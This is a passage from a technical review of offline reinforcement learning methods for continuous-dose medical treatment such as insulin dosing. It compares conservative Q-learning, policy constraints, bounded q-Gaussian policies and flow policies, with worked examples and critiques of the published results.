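A second defence lets training evaluate unfamiliar actions but lowers their estimates. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error. A common version of their method, CQL, minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\ln\!\int e^{Q(s,a)}da-\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big],$$

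where $y$ is the reward plus the discounted value of the next action. The logarithm acts as a soft maximum, so the penalty pushes hardest on the highest estimates. If two actions have Q-values of 5 and 2, about 95 per cent of the downward push falls on the first. The next term raises the values of logged actions, so an action that is common in the log largely escapes the penalty.

The effect is easiest to see with a finite list of actions and a version of the penalty that pushes down the policy's own actions. Setting the derivative to zero gives

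$$Q(s,a)=y-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}-1\right).$$

The estimate falls for actions that the policy takes more often than the clinicians did and rises for the others. Kumar and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is large enough, the policy's average estimated value is no higher than its true value, although individual estimates can still be too high.

The same formula shows that CQL can penalise a good action just for being rare. Suppose 10 per cent of the logged actions come from an expert, and the policy always copies the expert. Each update then lowers the value of the expert's action by $9\alpha$ and raises the others by $\alpha$, even though the log contains plenty of evidence for the expert's choice. If half the logged actions came from the expert, the value of the expert's action would fall by only $\alpha$. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*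 (2021) found that CQL's scores on simulated walking and running fell as the share of random data grew. The penalty may be one reason, but there may also have been fewer expert decisions to learn from.

CQL's guarantee that every Q-value is a lower bound, one of its main guarantees, also does not cover Gaussian policies. The proof assumes that the penalised actions lie within the support of the logged ones. With continuous doses, the log may hold a single action for a given state, and a sample from a Gaussian will almost never match it exactly, so the ratio in the formula has zero in the denominator. In practice the Q-network gives similar values to similar actions, so penalising a sampled dose also lowers the values of nearby doses, including logged ones. Kumar and colleagues extend their bound on the policy's average value to linear models and an idealised kind of neural network, but the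 result for an ordinary network still depends on how it generalises.

The strength of the penalty is therefore hard to choose. Lin and colleagues trained CQL with a squashed Gaussian on the two-cube task and counted the actions outside a region that held 95 per cent of a cloned policy's actions. The policy stayed closest to the clone at $\alpha=2$, but succeeded most often at $\alpha=10$. At higher values, success declined and coverage did not improve. Lin and colleagues suggest that a very strong penalty makes the Q-values too similar to distinguish good actions from bad ones.

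Li, Wang and colleagues tested a different kind of pessimism, which gives less weight to high predicted returns, on one puzzle task. Overestimation is measured here as a fraction of the range of returns in the log:

| Strength of pessimism | Overestimation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.380 | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.300 | 50.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.220 | 45.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.105 | 36.5% |
| Adjusted to the disagreement between two Q-networks | 0.165 | 51.5% |

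The strongest setting removed most of the overestimation but also lowered the success rate by 12.5 percentage points. The small gains in the table are well within the variation between training runs (a standard deviation of about 10 points). More accurate values evidently don't guarantee a better policy, because control depends on the ranking of actions.

### Keeping the policy near the data

The third defence restricts the policy so that training relies less on value estimates for actions unlike those in the log. Fujimoto and colleagues proposed one such method, BCQ, in 2018. It uses a generative model to propose actions like the logged ones, adjusts each proposal within a small range using a second network, and picks the action with the highest Q-value. They prove that in a finite, deterministic problem, a version of this method does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any logged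 state. With continuous actions, the result depends on the generative model. If the model proposes actions that fall between two clusters of logged actions, BCQ treats them as if they resembled logged actions.

TD3+BC uses a simpler penalty. It trains a policy that outputs one action, $\pi(s)$, to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-\|\pi(s)-a\|^2\big].$$

Suppose an action's true value is $-a^2$, so the best action is 0, and the logged actions average 2. The solution is $2/(1+\lambda)$, which is 1 when $\lambda=1$ and 0.2 when $\lambda=9$. It never reaches 0 for any finite $\lambda$, even if the Q-values are exact. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this kind of shortfall occurs whenever the logged action is not the best one and $\lambda$ is finite. In a two-dimensional version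 of the example, policies trained with squared-error, KL and likelihood penalties all settled between the data and the best action. Raising $\lambda$ reduces the shortfall but leaves the policy freer to exploit errors in $Q$.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues argue that a policy should not have to match the action frequencies in the log. If the behaviour policy acts almost at random, a policy that must resemble it will also act almost at random, even when the log contains enough information to do well. They propose a *support constraint*, which forbids actions whose density under the behaviour policy is at or below $\epsilon$ and lets the policy choose freely among the rest.

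Their bound on the policy's shortfall expresses the trade-off in two terms. One grows as the permitted policies move away from the data, and the other grows as the constraint excludes better policies. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first term is multiplied by 9,900 and the second by 100. These are worst-case figures, but they explain why the analysis favours caution about leaving the data.

No Gaussian policy can satisfy this constraint if the behaviour policy's density is at or below $\epsilon$ anywhere. The practical algorithm, BEAR, instead limits the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares a sample of the policy's actions with a sample of logged ones:

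$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E[k(x,x')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(x,y)]+\mathbb E[k(y,y')].$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ come from the policy, $y$ and $y'$ from the log, and $k$ measures how similar two actions are. BEAR needs no density estimate, but a small MMD does not ensure that the policy stays within the support.

In the steering example, with drivers at −0.8 and 0.8, the policy with more off-support samples has the lower MMD. With a bell-shaped $k$ of width 1 and unlimited samples, the wide Gaussian centred on the obstacle has a squared MMD of 0.016, although 82 per cent of its samples are off-support. A narrow Gaussian on one of the peaks has a squared MMD of 0.36, although almost all its samples are on-support. Reducing the width of $k$ to 0.1 narrows the difference but doesn't change the order. A limit on MMD would therefore reject the narrow Gaussian, which is the safer policy, before the wide one.

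### What limits on KL and Wasserstein distance guarantee

Many methods limit a statistical distance between the policy $\pi$ and the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$. Zhang and colleagues, who designed ReFORM to enforce a support constraint directly, prove two propositions about the most common distances. The first concerns the reverse KL divergence, the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_\beta)$ over the policy's actions. If this is finite, the policy's support lies inside the behaviour policy's, because any positive probability where $\pi_\beta$ is zero would make the ratio, and therefore the average, infinite.

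A policy can stay inside the support and still have an arbitrarily large KL. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two Gaussians with unit spread and means of $m$ and 0. Both have the whole number line as their support, but the KL between them is $m^2/2$. A limit on KL is therefore stricter than a support constraint. If the logged doses are uniform between −1 and 1, a policy that chooses uniformly from a supported interval of width 0.02 has a KL of $\ln 100$, or 4.6. A KL penalty therefore discourages precision even when the best dose is clear from the log.

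The second proposition concerns the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If a share $\delta$ of the probability moves a distance $d$, the 2-Wasserstein distance is at most $d\sqrt\delta$. Moving 1 per cent of the doses by 0.5 therefore gives a distance of at most 0.05, even if all the moved doses end up outside the data. Zhang and colleagues prove that whenever the data leave some actions uncovered, an off-support policy exists within any positive Wasserstein distance of the behaviour policy.

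An advantage of Wasserstein distance is that it penalizes an action just outside the data lightly and one far away more heavily, which fits how risk usually grows with distance from the evidence. The KL to the true data distribution is infinite in both cases. But the average distance can be small even when a few actions are extreme, which could be unacceptable in dosing.

In a two-dimensional test, Zhang and colleagues found that a policy trained with a Wasserstein penalty produced off-support actions when optimized for high Q-values. On tasks with data from a poor, noisy controller, a penalty ten times stronger than the standard setting limited improvement, and one ten times weaker worked better than the standard. An engineer who has only logged hospital data cannot safely find the right setting by trial and error.

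Weighted regression, which uses the forward KL, has weaker guarantees than either. The forward KL from any data with finite variance to a Gaussian is finite. For data uniform between −1 and 1, the forward KL to a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 is only 0.20, although 4.6 per cent of the Gaussian's actions fall outside that range.

### How a fitted Gaussian voids the KL guarantee

The same example shows why the reverse KL guarantee fails in practice. The policy's KL relative to the true uniform distribution is infinite because 4.6 per cent of the policy's probability lies outside the support. Every other Gaussian also has infinite KL, so the exact penalty can't guide training towards a better one.

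In practice, engineers don't know the true distribution and often use a cloned Gaussian in its place. The maximum-likelihood fit to the uniform data has a mean of 0 and a spread of $1/\sqrt3$, or 0.577. The policy's KL to this clone is

$$\ln\frac{0.577}{0.5}+\frac{0.5^2}{2\times0.577^2}-\frac12\approx0.02.$$

The penalty is now tiny, but the policy still puts 4.6 per cent of its actions outside the data. Zhang and colleagues' proposition remains true, but it now applies to the clone's support, which is the whole number line.

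Tightening the penalty makes matters worse. The KL reaches zero when the policy equals the clone, and the clone puts 8.3 per cent of its actions outside the data. The table compares both Gaussians with a policy that chooses uniformly between 0.7 and 0.9, well inside the data:

| Policy | Outside the data | KL to the true distribution | KL to the fitted Gaussian | Wasserstein distance to the data |
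|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, spread 0.577 (the clone) | 8.3% | infinite | 0 | 0.12 |
| Gaussian, spread 0.5 | 4.6% | infinite | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Uniform from 0.7 to 0.9 | 0% | 2.3 | 2.9 | 0.95 |

The last two columns are the penalties that training can use, and both are lowest for the policy that leaves the data most often.

A better density model restores part of the guarantee. If the model gave uncovered actions a density of $10^{-6}$ instead of zero, the KL would be 0.56 for the Gaussian with spread 0.5 and 0.92 for the clone. The penalty would then rank the two Gaussians correctly, but it would still be highest for the narrow policy that never leaves the data. Penalising only sampled actions whose estimated density is below epsilon avoids that problem. This approximates a support constraint, as long as the density model assigns low density to the gaps.

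### How value errors grow away from the data

In recent work, Li, Wang and colleagues tried to measure the errors that these defences are meant to contain. They took 128 held-out state-action pairs from a simulated puzzle task and blended each logged action with a random one in six proportions, from fully logged to fully random. For each blend, they ran the simulator 64 times, taking the blended action first and then following the trained policy, and compared the average return with the Q-networks' prediction.

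Two Q-networks trained on the same log tended to disagree more at the blends where the predictions were worse. The rank correlation was 0.943, which means that only one neighbouring pair of the six blends was out of order. Disagreement is therefore a warning sign that can be computed without a simulator. However, the correlation compares averages for whole blends, so it doesn't show that disagreement would catch a single dangerous dose. Two networks trained on the same log can also agree on a wrong value.

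*Proximal Action Replacement* gives a lower bound on the Q-network's training loss that grows with the squared distance between the policy's next action and the behaviour policy's. The squared distance is multiplied by a factor that depends on how much the slope of $Q$ varies, and this factor is zero if the slope is the same everywhere. Training loss measures how well $Q$ fits its own targets, which may be wrong, so a low loss doesn't show that the values of unfamiliar actions are accurate.

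Lin and colleagues measured how far policies drift when training uses such values. They trained three diffusion policies from the same starting point on a task where a four-legged robot moves a ball, and counted the actions outside a region designed to hold 95 per cent of a cloned policy's actions. Pure copying put 6.8 per cent of actions outside the region, compared with 16.8 per cent for a method that maximises Q-values with a copying penalty and 31.3 per cent for a form of weighted regression. Actions outside the region tended to have higher estimated values, as expected from the feedback between policy and Q-values.

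Weighted regression came out worst, although it learns only from logged actions. This is possibly because this version scored logged actions with a Gaussian of fixed spread, which can pull a policy towards the average of several good actions. The measure may also exaggerate the drift. The region excludes the rarest 5 per cent of the clone's own actions, so a policy that correctly favours a rare but well-supported action counts as outside it. Lin and colleagues also measured the region in a two-dimensional projection, which can hide some gaps and distort others.

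All these defences apply only in states that appear in the log. CQL and TD3+BC were the two standard methods that strayed into low-value states in Mao and colleagues' running task, even though CQL uses pessimistic value estimates and TD3+BC penalises actions that differ from the logged ones.

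## Policies that give most actions zero probability

Value penalties and distance limits make a Gaussian policy less likely to choose a poorly supported dose, but can't reduce the probability to zero. In 2023 Li and colleagues proposed quasi-optimal learning, which derives the shape of the policy from the Q-values and gives zero probability to every dose whose value is below a threshold. In *Fat-to-Thin Policy Optimization*, Zhu and colleagues later found a way to train such policies by likelihood, as most offline methods do.

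### How the threshold works

An ordinary Q-learning update sets the value of a state to the value of its best action. Li and colleagues use a softer maximum over whole distributions:

$$V(s)=\max_\pi\int\Big[Q(s,a)\,\pi(a|s)+\mu\,\pi(a|s)\big(1-\pi(a|s)\big)\Big]da.$$

Because the probabilities add up to 1, the second term equals $\mu-\mu\int\pi^2\,da$. The update therefore favours high Q-values but penalises the policy for concentrating its probability, and a larger $\mu$ strengthens the penalty.

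This penalty comes from the Tsallis entropies, a family indexed by a number $q$. Li and colleagues use $q=2$. As $q$ approaches 1, the family approaches the ordinary entropy used by soft actor-critic, and *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that every action then keeps positive probability. This happens because ordinary entropy, $-\pi\ln\pi$, has infinite slope at $\pi=0$, so giving a bad action a little probability always improves the objective. With $q=2$, the slope at zero is only $\mu$, so a bad enough action gets zero probability.

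At the optimum, moving a little probability from one supported action to another can't help. The quantity $Q(s,a)+\mu-2\mu\,\pi(a|s)$ must therefore be the same for all of them, which gives

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{[Q(s,a)-\tau(s)]_+}{2\mu},\qquad \int[Q(s,a)-\tau(s)]_+\,da=2\mu,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. To find the threshold $\tau$, draw the Q-values as a curve over the doses and lower a horizontal line from the top until the area between curve and line is $2\mu$. The policy uses only the doses where the curve is above the line. (The paper's own formula for the support has this backwards. It selects actions for which the area above their value exceeds $2\mu$, and those are the ones to exclude.)

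A small $\mu$ restricts the policy to a narrow band around the best dose, and a very large $\mu$ spreads it evenly over all doses. Since $2\mu$ is an area with units of value times dose, the engineer has to rescale $\mu$ whenever the units of either change.

The support can also have several separate parts. Suppose that in the insulin example with two dosing habits, Q has equally high peaks at 0 and +3 and falls by 1.5 times the squared distance from the nearer peak. With $\mu=0.001$, the policy uses only doses within 0.08 of 0 or +3, which no Gaussian can do.

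### The quadratic case

The threshold has a simple formula when Q is a downward-opening parabola in the dose, $Q=-\alpha_1a^2+\alpha_2a+\alpha_3$ with $\alpha_1>0$. The best dose is $m=\alpha_2/(2\alpha_1)$, and a dose at distance $x$ from it is worth $\alpha_1x^2$ less. By symmetry, the support runs from $m-l$ to $m+l$ for some half-width $l$. The area condition becomes

$$\int_{-l}^{l}\alpha_1(l^2-x^2)\,dx=\tfrac43\alpha_1l^3=2\mu,\qquad\text{so}\qquad l=\Big(\frac{3\mu}{2\alpha_1}\Big)^{1/3}.$$

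Dividing the height of the curve above the line by $2\mu$ gives the density:

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{3}{4l^3}\big[l^2-(a-m)^2\big]_+.$$

This is an upside-down parabola with a standard deviation of $l/\sqrt5$. It belongs to the q-Gaussian family, where it has the index $q=0$. (The index of 2 above numbers the entropies, which follow a different convention.) For $\alpha_1=1.5$ the half-width is simply the cube root of $\mu$:

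| $\mu$ | Half-width of the support | Value lost at the edge | Highest density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.015 | 7.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

With $\mu=0.001$, the policy allows only doses within 0.1 of the best one. Making $\mu$ eight times as large only doubles the width of the support. The support also widens when Q is flatter. If $\alpha_1$ were 0.0015 instead of 1.5, the half-width at $\mu=0.001$ would be 1. A support this wide is reasonable if the evidence shows that the dose hardly matters, but Q may also be flat because the log has too little data to distinguish the doses.

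Li and colleagues derive the same interval, but the density they print has three wrong signs. In their notation it should read

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\Big[\tfrac32\Big(\frac{\alpha_1}{12\mu}\Big)^{1/3}-\frac{\alpha_1}{2\mu}\Big(a-\frac{\alpha_2}{2\alpha_1}\Big)^2\Big]_+.$$

With the numbers above, the printed version gives a function that is zero within 0.1 of $-m$ and grows without limit farther away, almost the opposite of the intended policy.

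The closed form assumes that any real number is a permitted dose, so the policy's support can extend past the device's limits even though it is bounded. If the best dose is 0.95, the half-width is 0.1 and the device limit is 1, about 16 per cent of the samples exceed the limit. The engineer can avoid this by integrating only over permitted doses in the area condition, which cuts the support off at the limit.

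### Training without a log-likelihood

Quasi-optimal learning never takes the logarithm of the policy's density, so a logged dose outside the support causes no infinite loss. Training uses the condition for the optimum instead. For a logged decision, define the error

$$\Lambda=r+\gamma V(s')-\mu\big(2\pi(a|s)-1\big)-\eta(s)+\varpi(s,a)-V(s).$$

At the solution, the average of $\Lambda$ over next states is zero for every state and action. $\eta$ is a correction that depends only on the state. $\varpi$ is zero for doses that the policy uses, and for other doses it makes up the difference between their value and the threshold. Because the condition holds for every action, training can use the logged doses without correcting for differences between the policy and the clinicians.

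Squaring $\Lambda$ would count random variation in the next glucose reading as an error in the model. Li and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the errors from two different decisions in the same trajectory, giving more weight to pairs with similar states and actions. The random variation averages out, leaving the errors that similar decisions share.

In practice they model Q as a quadratic function of the dose:

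$$Q(s,a)=-e^{\theta_1^\top\varphi(s)}a^2+\theta_2^\top\varphi(s)\,a+\theta_3^\top\varphi(s),$$

where $\varphi(s)$ is a list of features of the state chosen by the designer. The exponential keeps the first coefficient negative, so the parabola always has a single maximum. The three sets of weights $\theta$ determine the values and the policy together. Since the loss can have several low points, training tries 200 random starting values and continues from the best. On the two simpler simulations, a run took between 23 and 60 seconds on a laptop-class processor, about as long as soft actor-critic.

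### Results in simulated treatment

Li and colleagues tested quasi-optimal learning on four simulated treatment problems, with logs of 25 or 50 trajectories of 24 or 36 decisions each. The comparison included soft actor-critic (SAC) and BEAR, which use Gaussian policies, DDPG, which outputs a single dose, and the pessimistic method CQL. It also included IQN, which learns the whole distribution of returns and can therefore avoid risky actions. Over 50 repetitions, quasi-optimal learning had the highest returns in all four problems, and its returns varied relatively little between runs. It still had the highest returns with logs of 10,000 decisions, although the neural-network methods improved.

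Two of the four simulated problems favoured the method because their reward is a downward-opening parabola in the dose, so a quadratic Q is close to the right shape. The method also performed best in the other two, where the reward has no squared dose term. Those results are more persuasive because Li and colleagues included these two problems to test a single-peaked policy where the best policy might have several peaks.

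The logged doses are uniform in all four problems, so the simulations can't test how the method behaves when a plausible dose is missing from the data.

### Results on the Ohio diabetes data

The real-data test used the OhioT1DM dataset, which holds eight weeks of records for each of 12 people with type 1 diabetes. Li and colleagues treated each person as a separate dataset and each day as a trajectory. The state contained glucose, carbohydrate intake and either acceleration or heart rate, and the action was an insulin dose. For a glucose level $G$ in mg/dL, the reward was

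$$r=-\frac{[G-140]_+^{1.1}+[80-G]_+^2}{30}.$$

The formula gives a glucose level of 217 a penalty of about 4.0 points and a level of 60 a penalty of 13.3, so it treats low glucose as the greater danger.

They drew 10 or 20 days at random for each person, trained every method on them and repeated this 50 times. The table gives the improvement over the return observed in the log, averaged here over the 12 people, for six of the eight methods:

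| Method | Average improvement | People for whom it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-optimal learning | 17.8 | 9 |
| IQN | 16.5 | 0 |
| CQL | 16.4 | 2 |
| DDPG | 14.8 | 0 |
| SAC | 14.3 | 1 |
| BEAR | 14.3 | 0 |

Some of the nine wins are narrow. For one person, the lead over IQN was 15.4 to 15.2, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.7. The results also don't suggest that the Gaussian's tails cause most of the gap. DDPG outputs a single dose, so it has no tails, but it scored only half a point more than SAC.

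These returns are estimated from the same records that trained the policies, and nobody gave the recommended doses to a patient. Li and colleagues also chose $\mu$ for each person from six settings, taking the one with the highest fitted value after subtracting the bonus of $\mu/(1-\gamma)$ that the softer maximum can add. In the simulations, this choice also maximised the actual return. The diabetes records cannot be used to check this, and if the fitted value is too high for one setting, the selection will favour that setting.

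Li and colleagues also tested safety. They took the recorded states that had led to a glucose level outside 80 to 140 mg/dL and used a model fitted to the log to predict the next level under each policy. In 1,000 simulated transitions, the next level was in the safe range 82.2 per cent of the time for quasi-optimal learning, 67.3 per cent for IQN and 44.6 per cent for SAC. The test lacks a matching figure for the doses actually given, which is needed because some of the selected states ended badly by chance, and even the original dose would sometimes lead to a safe level if the transition were repeated. The fitted model is also least reliable for doses that the person rarely took.

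For one state with a glucose level of 217, the policy allowed doses from 3.15 to 6.19 units. SAC's policy gave appreciable probability to much lower and higher doses, and IQN's range was wider than the first policy's but narrower than SAC's. The narrow range offers little reassurance because small differences in estimated value determine its edges. In the quadratic case, the value lost at the edge is $3\mu/(2l)$, which here is almost exactly $\mu$. Li and colleagues set $\mu$ between 0.05 and 0.2 for these patients, so the estimated value of a dose of 6.19 is at most 0.2 points below that of the best dose.

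An error in the peak's position would matter more than an error in the width. The peak in this example is at 4.67 units. If the true $\alpha_1$ were 20 per cent smaller and $\alpha_2$ were unchanged, the range would become 4.20 to 7.48. Li and colleagues write that the method needs validation in controlled settings and should not be used alone or in place of human experts.

### Estimated value decides the support

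The threshold formula does not include the behaviour policy. If Q is too high at a dose that no clinician has tried, the policy moves to that dose and may give zero probability to every dose with evidence behind it. A small $\mu$ makes this worse by excluding well-documented doses that a wider policy would still sometimes choose. A narrow region is a conservative recommendation, as Li and colleagues describe it, only if the Q values are accurate.

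A quadratic Q can produce this failure even when its values at the logged doses are correct. In the example with two dosing habits, suppose changes of 0 and +3 are equally good. Any downward-opening parabola with equal values at both has its peak at +1.5. With $\alpha_1=0.5$ and $\mu=0.1$, the policy's support runs from +0.83 to +2.17, entirely inside the gap between the habits. The off-support rate is then 100 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for the fitted Gaussian.

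The general method could have kept two separate regions, but the practical version could not because its quadratic Q allows only one peak. Li and colleagues' bound on the error in the learned values includes a term for this kind of mismatch.

The theory rules out gaps by assuming that the density of logged actions never falls below a positive minimum. No density on an unbounded range of doses can satisfy this assumption, because it would integrate to infinity. The theory therefore does not cover the two simulations that allow any real number as a dose.

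*LASER* and *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* instead use support constraints, which determine the allowed actions from the data. These constraints can allow a poor dose because clinicians often gave it, while quasi-optimal learning can allow an untested dose whose value the model overestimates.

An engineer can combine the two by restricting the maximum, and therefore the integral in the area condition, to doses in the epsilon-support. In the example above, the policy would use changes from +0.33 to +0.77 and from +2.23 to +2.67. These are all in the support, but they lie at the inner edges of the two habits because the fitted parabola still peaks between the habits. The restriction prevents off-support doses but doesn't correct Q, and it requires a density model that assigns low density to the gap.

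### Fat-to-Thin: learning with one policy and acting with another

Quasi-optimal learning relies on hand-designed features, which Zhu and colleagues consider suitable only for simple problems. Neural-network methods usually fit a policy using log-likelihood, which is minus infinity for any logged action outside a bounded policy's support. This is likely to happen early in training, when the support may still be in the wrong place.

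Researchers had tried several ways to handle actions that have zero probability under the current policy. One was to replace each of these actions with the nearest of several samples from the policy. In high dimensions, samples rarely fall near the edge of the support, so the replacement is poor, and learning was slow on a simulated running task. Another was to minimise the reverse KL divergence to the behaviour policy, which needs only samples from the policy being trained. This also worked badly, possibly because the samples stay close to the policy's current peak and so do little to move it.

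Zhu and colleagues divide the work between two q-Gaussians. The general density is

$$\pi(a|s)\propto\Big[1-(1-q)\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big]_+^{1/(1-q)},$$

where $\mu$ is now the centre of the distribution and no longer the price of concentration. For $q$ below 1, the support ends at a distance of $\sigma\sqrt{2/(1-q)}$ from the centre. The *proposal* policy uses $q=2$, which is the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, and learns from the log. The *actor* uses $q=0$, the same parabola as in quasi-optimal learning, and is the only one that controls the device. Zhu and colleagues repeat these steps during training:

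1. Draw states and actions from the log and estimate their values.
2. Raise the proposal's log-likelihood of each logged action, with weight $[1+(Q-V)/\lambda]_+$. An action whose value is at least $\lambda$ below $V$, the estimated value of the state, gets no weight. (Exponential weights never reach zero.)
3. Copy the proposal's centre to the actor.
4. Sample actions from the actor and adjust it to reduce the reverse KL divergence from the actor to the proposal.

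Neither calculation takes the logarithm of zero, because the proposal gives every logged action a finite log-likelihood and the actor only has to evaluate actions that it proposes itself.

Step 4 has a side effect that the paper does not discuss. It estimates the divergence by averaging

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{proposal}}}{\pi_{\text{actor}}}-1-\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{proposal}}}{\pi_{\text{actor}}}$$

over the actor's samples. Zhu and colleagues call this estimator unbiased, but that holds only if the actor's support covers the proposal's. With a bounded actor, the average is too low by exactly the probability that the proposal puts outside the actor's support, which favours narrow actors. For a Cauchy proposal in one dimension, minimising the true divergence gives the actor a half-width of 3.3 times the proposal's scale, while minimising the estimate gives 2.3. For dosing, the narrower policy may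 be welcome, but it is partly a product of the estimator.

Because the proposal learns from logged actions, the actor stays closer to the data than a policy derived from Q alone, but it can still put probability in a gap in the data. In the example with two equally common and equally good dosing habits, the best-fitting Cauchy is centred on +1.5 with a scale of about 1.5. The actor has the same centre, and about 46 per cent of its samples are off-support, only slightly fewer than the Gaussian's 50 per cent. Cutting off the tails removes some of the extreme doses but doesn't remove the probability in the gap.

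### What Fat-to-Thin achieved

The dosing test reused the hardest of Li and colleagues' simulations, with 50 logged trajectories of 24 decisions each. Fat-to-Thin had the highest score over 10 runs, and its final policy chose randomly within a narrow range of doses. The policies from IQL and another baseline remained much more spread out. Sparse Q-learning, which approximates a bounded policy with a Gaussian, ended up choosing nearly the same dose every time. All the baselines scored in a lower range except SPOT, which constrains the policy by the density of the behaviour policy.

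How much this says about safety depends on the reward, and the paper is inconsistent about it. The text says that the reward encodes danger as a cumulative dose above a set threshold. The printed formula contains neither a dose nor a threshold:

$$r=\Big(\frac{s_1}{2}\Big)^3+\Big(\frac{s_2}{2}\Big)^3+s_3+s_4+2\Big[\Big(\frac{s_5}{2}\Big)^3+\Big(\frac{s_6}{2}\Big)^3\Big]+\frac{s_7+s_8}{2}.$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_8$ are the eight state variables after the dose. The dose raises the first four and lowers the last four, and it affects the reward only through these variables. If all eight start at zero and there is no noise, the first four become $x$ and the last four become $-x$, where $x$ rises towards 1 as the dose increases. The reward is then $x-x^3/4$, which increases with $x$ over this range, so the largest dose is best.

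That contradicts the paper's description of a single best dose with toxicity above it. The description better fits another of Li and colleagues' simulations, where the reward subtracts a multiple of the squared dose, although that formula has no threshold either. Because their policy's reward never fell to zero, Zhu and colleagues infer that it caused no danger, but the printed formula can't support that inference. Anyone relying on the result should first check the reward in the released code. The paper acknowledges that a high reward may not always mean a safe policy.

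On nine D4RL datasets from the MuJoCo physics simulator, covering three robots and three mixtures of data quality, Fat-to-Thin matched and sometimes beat methods with unbounded policies. Using the heavy-tailed proposal alone gave about the same scores, so the bounded actor had little effect on them. Replacing the heavy-tailed proposal with a squashed Gaussian lowered the scores on all but one dataset. Any advantage in score therefore seems to come from the heavy tails used in learning. Giving most actions zero probability is a separate benefit that the scores don't measure.

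Earlier results fit this interpretation. In *q-exponential family for policy optimization*, Zhu and colleagues replaced the Gaussian in an offline method with a heavy-tailed q-Gaussian and found consistently better performance across benchmarks. Fat-to-Thin lets engineers use heavy tails in training and discard them before deployment.

Zhu and colleagues also compared their bounded actor with a clipped Gaussian trained by IQL on the running task. Clipping put so much of the Gaussian's probability on the limits that the policy acted almost like a switch between two extremes, while the bounded actor kept a smooth peak. They call the clipped policy's actions unsafe, but the comparison shows only the shapes of the two policies and does not measure harm. Full torque may simply be effective for a simulated runner, whereas an infusion pump that alternated between stopping and its maximum rate could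 harm a patient.

The bounded actor can also produce actions outside the device limits. Zhu and colleagues cap $\sigma$ at the upper action limit. With limits of −1 and 1, a centre of 0 and $\sigma=1$, the support extends from −1.41 to 1.41 and 12 per cent of samples are out of range. A trained actor's distribution is usually much narrower, but the engineer should still calculate the out-of-range share and enforce the limits separately.

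The main practical drawback of Fat-to-Thin is training time. A million steps took about 15 hours, compared with 6 for IQL, 6.5 for the heavy-tailed policy alone and 8.5 for the slowest baseline with a reported time. Choosing an action takes about as long as with a Gaussian, because only the actor runs on the device. For a hospital that trains a policy occasionally, the extra hours are minor compared with the gap problem.

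### Related methods from 2025 and 2026

*Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the 2023 paper on quasi-optimal learning, addresses a different weakness of medical logs. Some recorded decisions depended on information the record omits, such as an upcoming meal. The method uses other recorded variables as indirect evidence of the missing one. In health care, a suitable variable might be which doctor or hospital treated the patient, provided that it meets strict independence conditions. The algorithm then searches for the best policy within a pre-specified class, a practice the 2023 paper criticised. It may correct values that hidden information has distorted, but it does not remove poor doses from the policy's support.

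*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) assumes a behaviour policy that stays within a known safe set, instead of deriving that set from Q. It estimates the value of the next state from actions drawn from this policy. For continuous actions, however, it adds Gaussian noise to the policy's action to obtain a density. The noise has the whole number line as its support, so sampled actions are no longer strictly guaranteed to stay within the safe set, although they will rarely fall outside it if the noise is small.

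The case for policies that give most actions zero probability remains stronger for discrete actions than for continuous ones such as doses. *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* reports more stable learning and the automatic removal of bad actions in large discrete action spaces. In a discrete problem, the method can estimate each action's value separately, without assuming anything about the shape of Q between actions. A dosing policy needs such an assumption, and the evidence that it holds comes mostly from simulations with complete coverage.

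*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a harder test. It trains offline policies with continuous doses on fixed data, then runs them in the patient simulators that generated the data. The simulators can respond to doses missing from the log, which the models fitted to the Ohio records could not do reliably. An engineer could test quasi-optimal learning or Fat-to-Thin properly by removing a band of doses from such a log, training on the rest and counting how often the bounded policy settles in the missing band.

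## Diffusion and flow policies

Fat-to-Thin removes a policy's tails, but its actor has a single peak, so it still assigns probability to doses between two dosing habits. Diffusion and flow policies can represent several peaks. They turn random noise into an action through a series of small learned steps, and similar noise values can lead to very different actions.

### From noise to an action

A flow policy draws a noise value $z$ and moves it from time 0 to time 1. A neural network supplies the velocity at each position and time, and the position at time 1 is the action. For training, the engineer pairs each logged action $a$ with a random $z$, picks a random time $t$ and marks the point $x_t=(1-t)z+ta$ on the straight line between them. The network learns the velocity along that line by minimising

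$$\mathbb E\,\big\|v(t,x_t;s)-(a-z)\big\|^2 .$$

Because the loss is a squared error, the network still learns an average, as do the regression policies that steer into the obstacle. But it averages only over lines that pass through the same point at the same time, and late in the process nearly all of those lines lead to the same peak.

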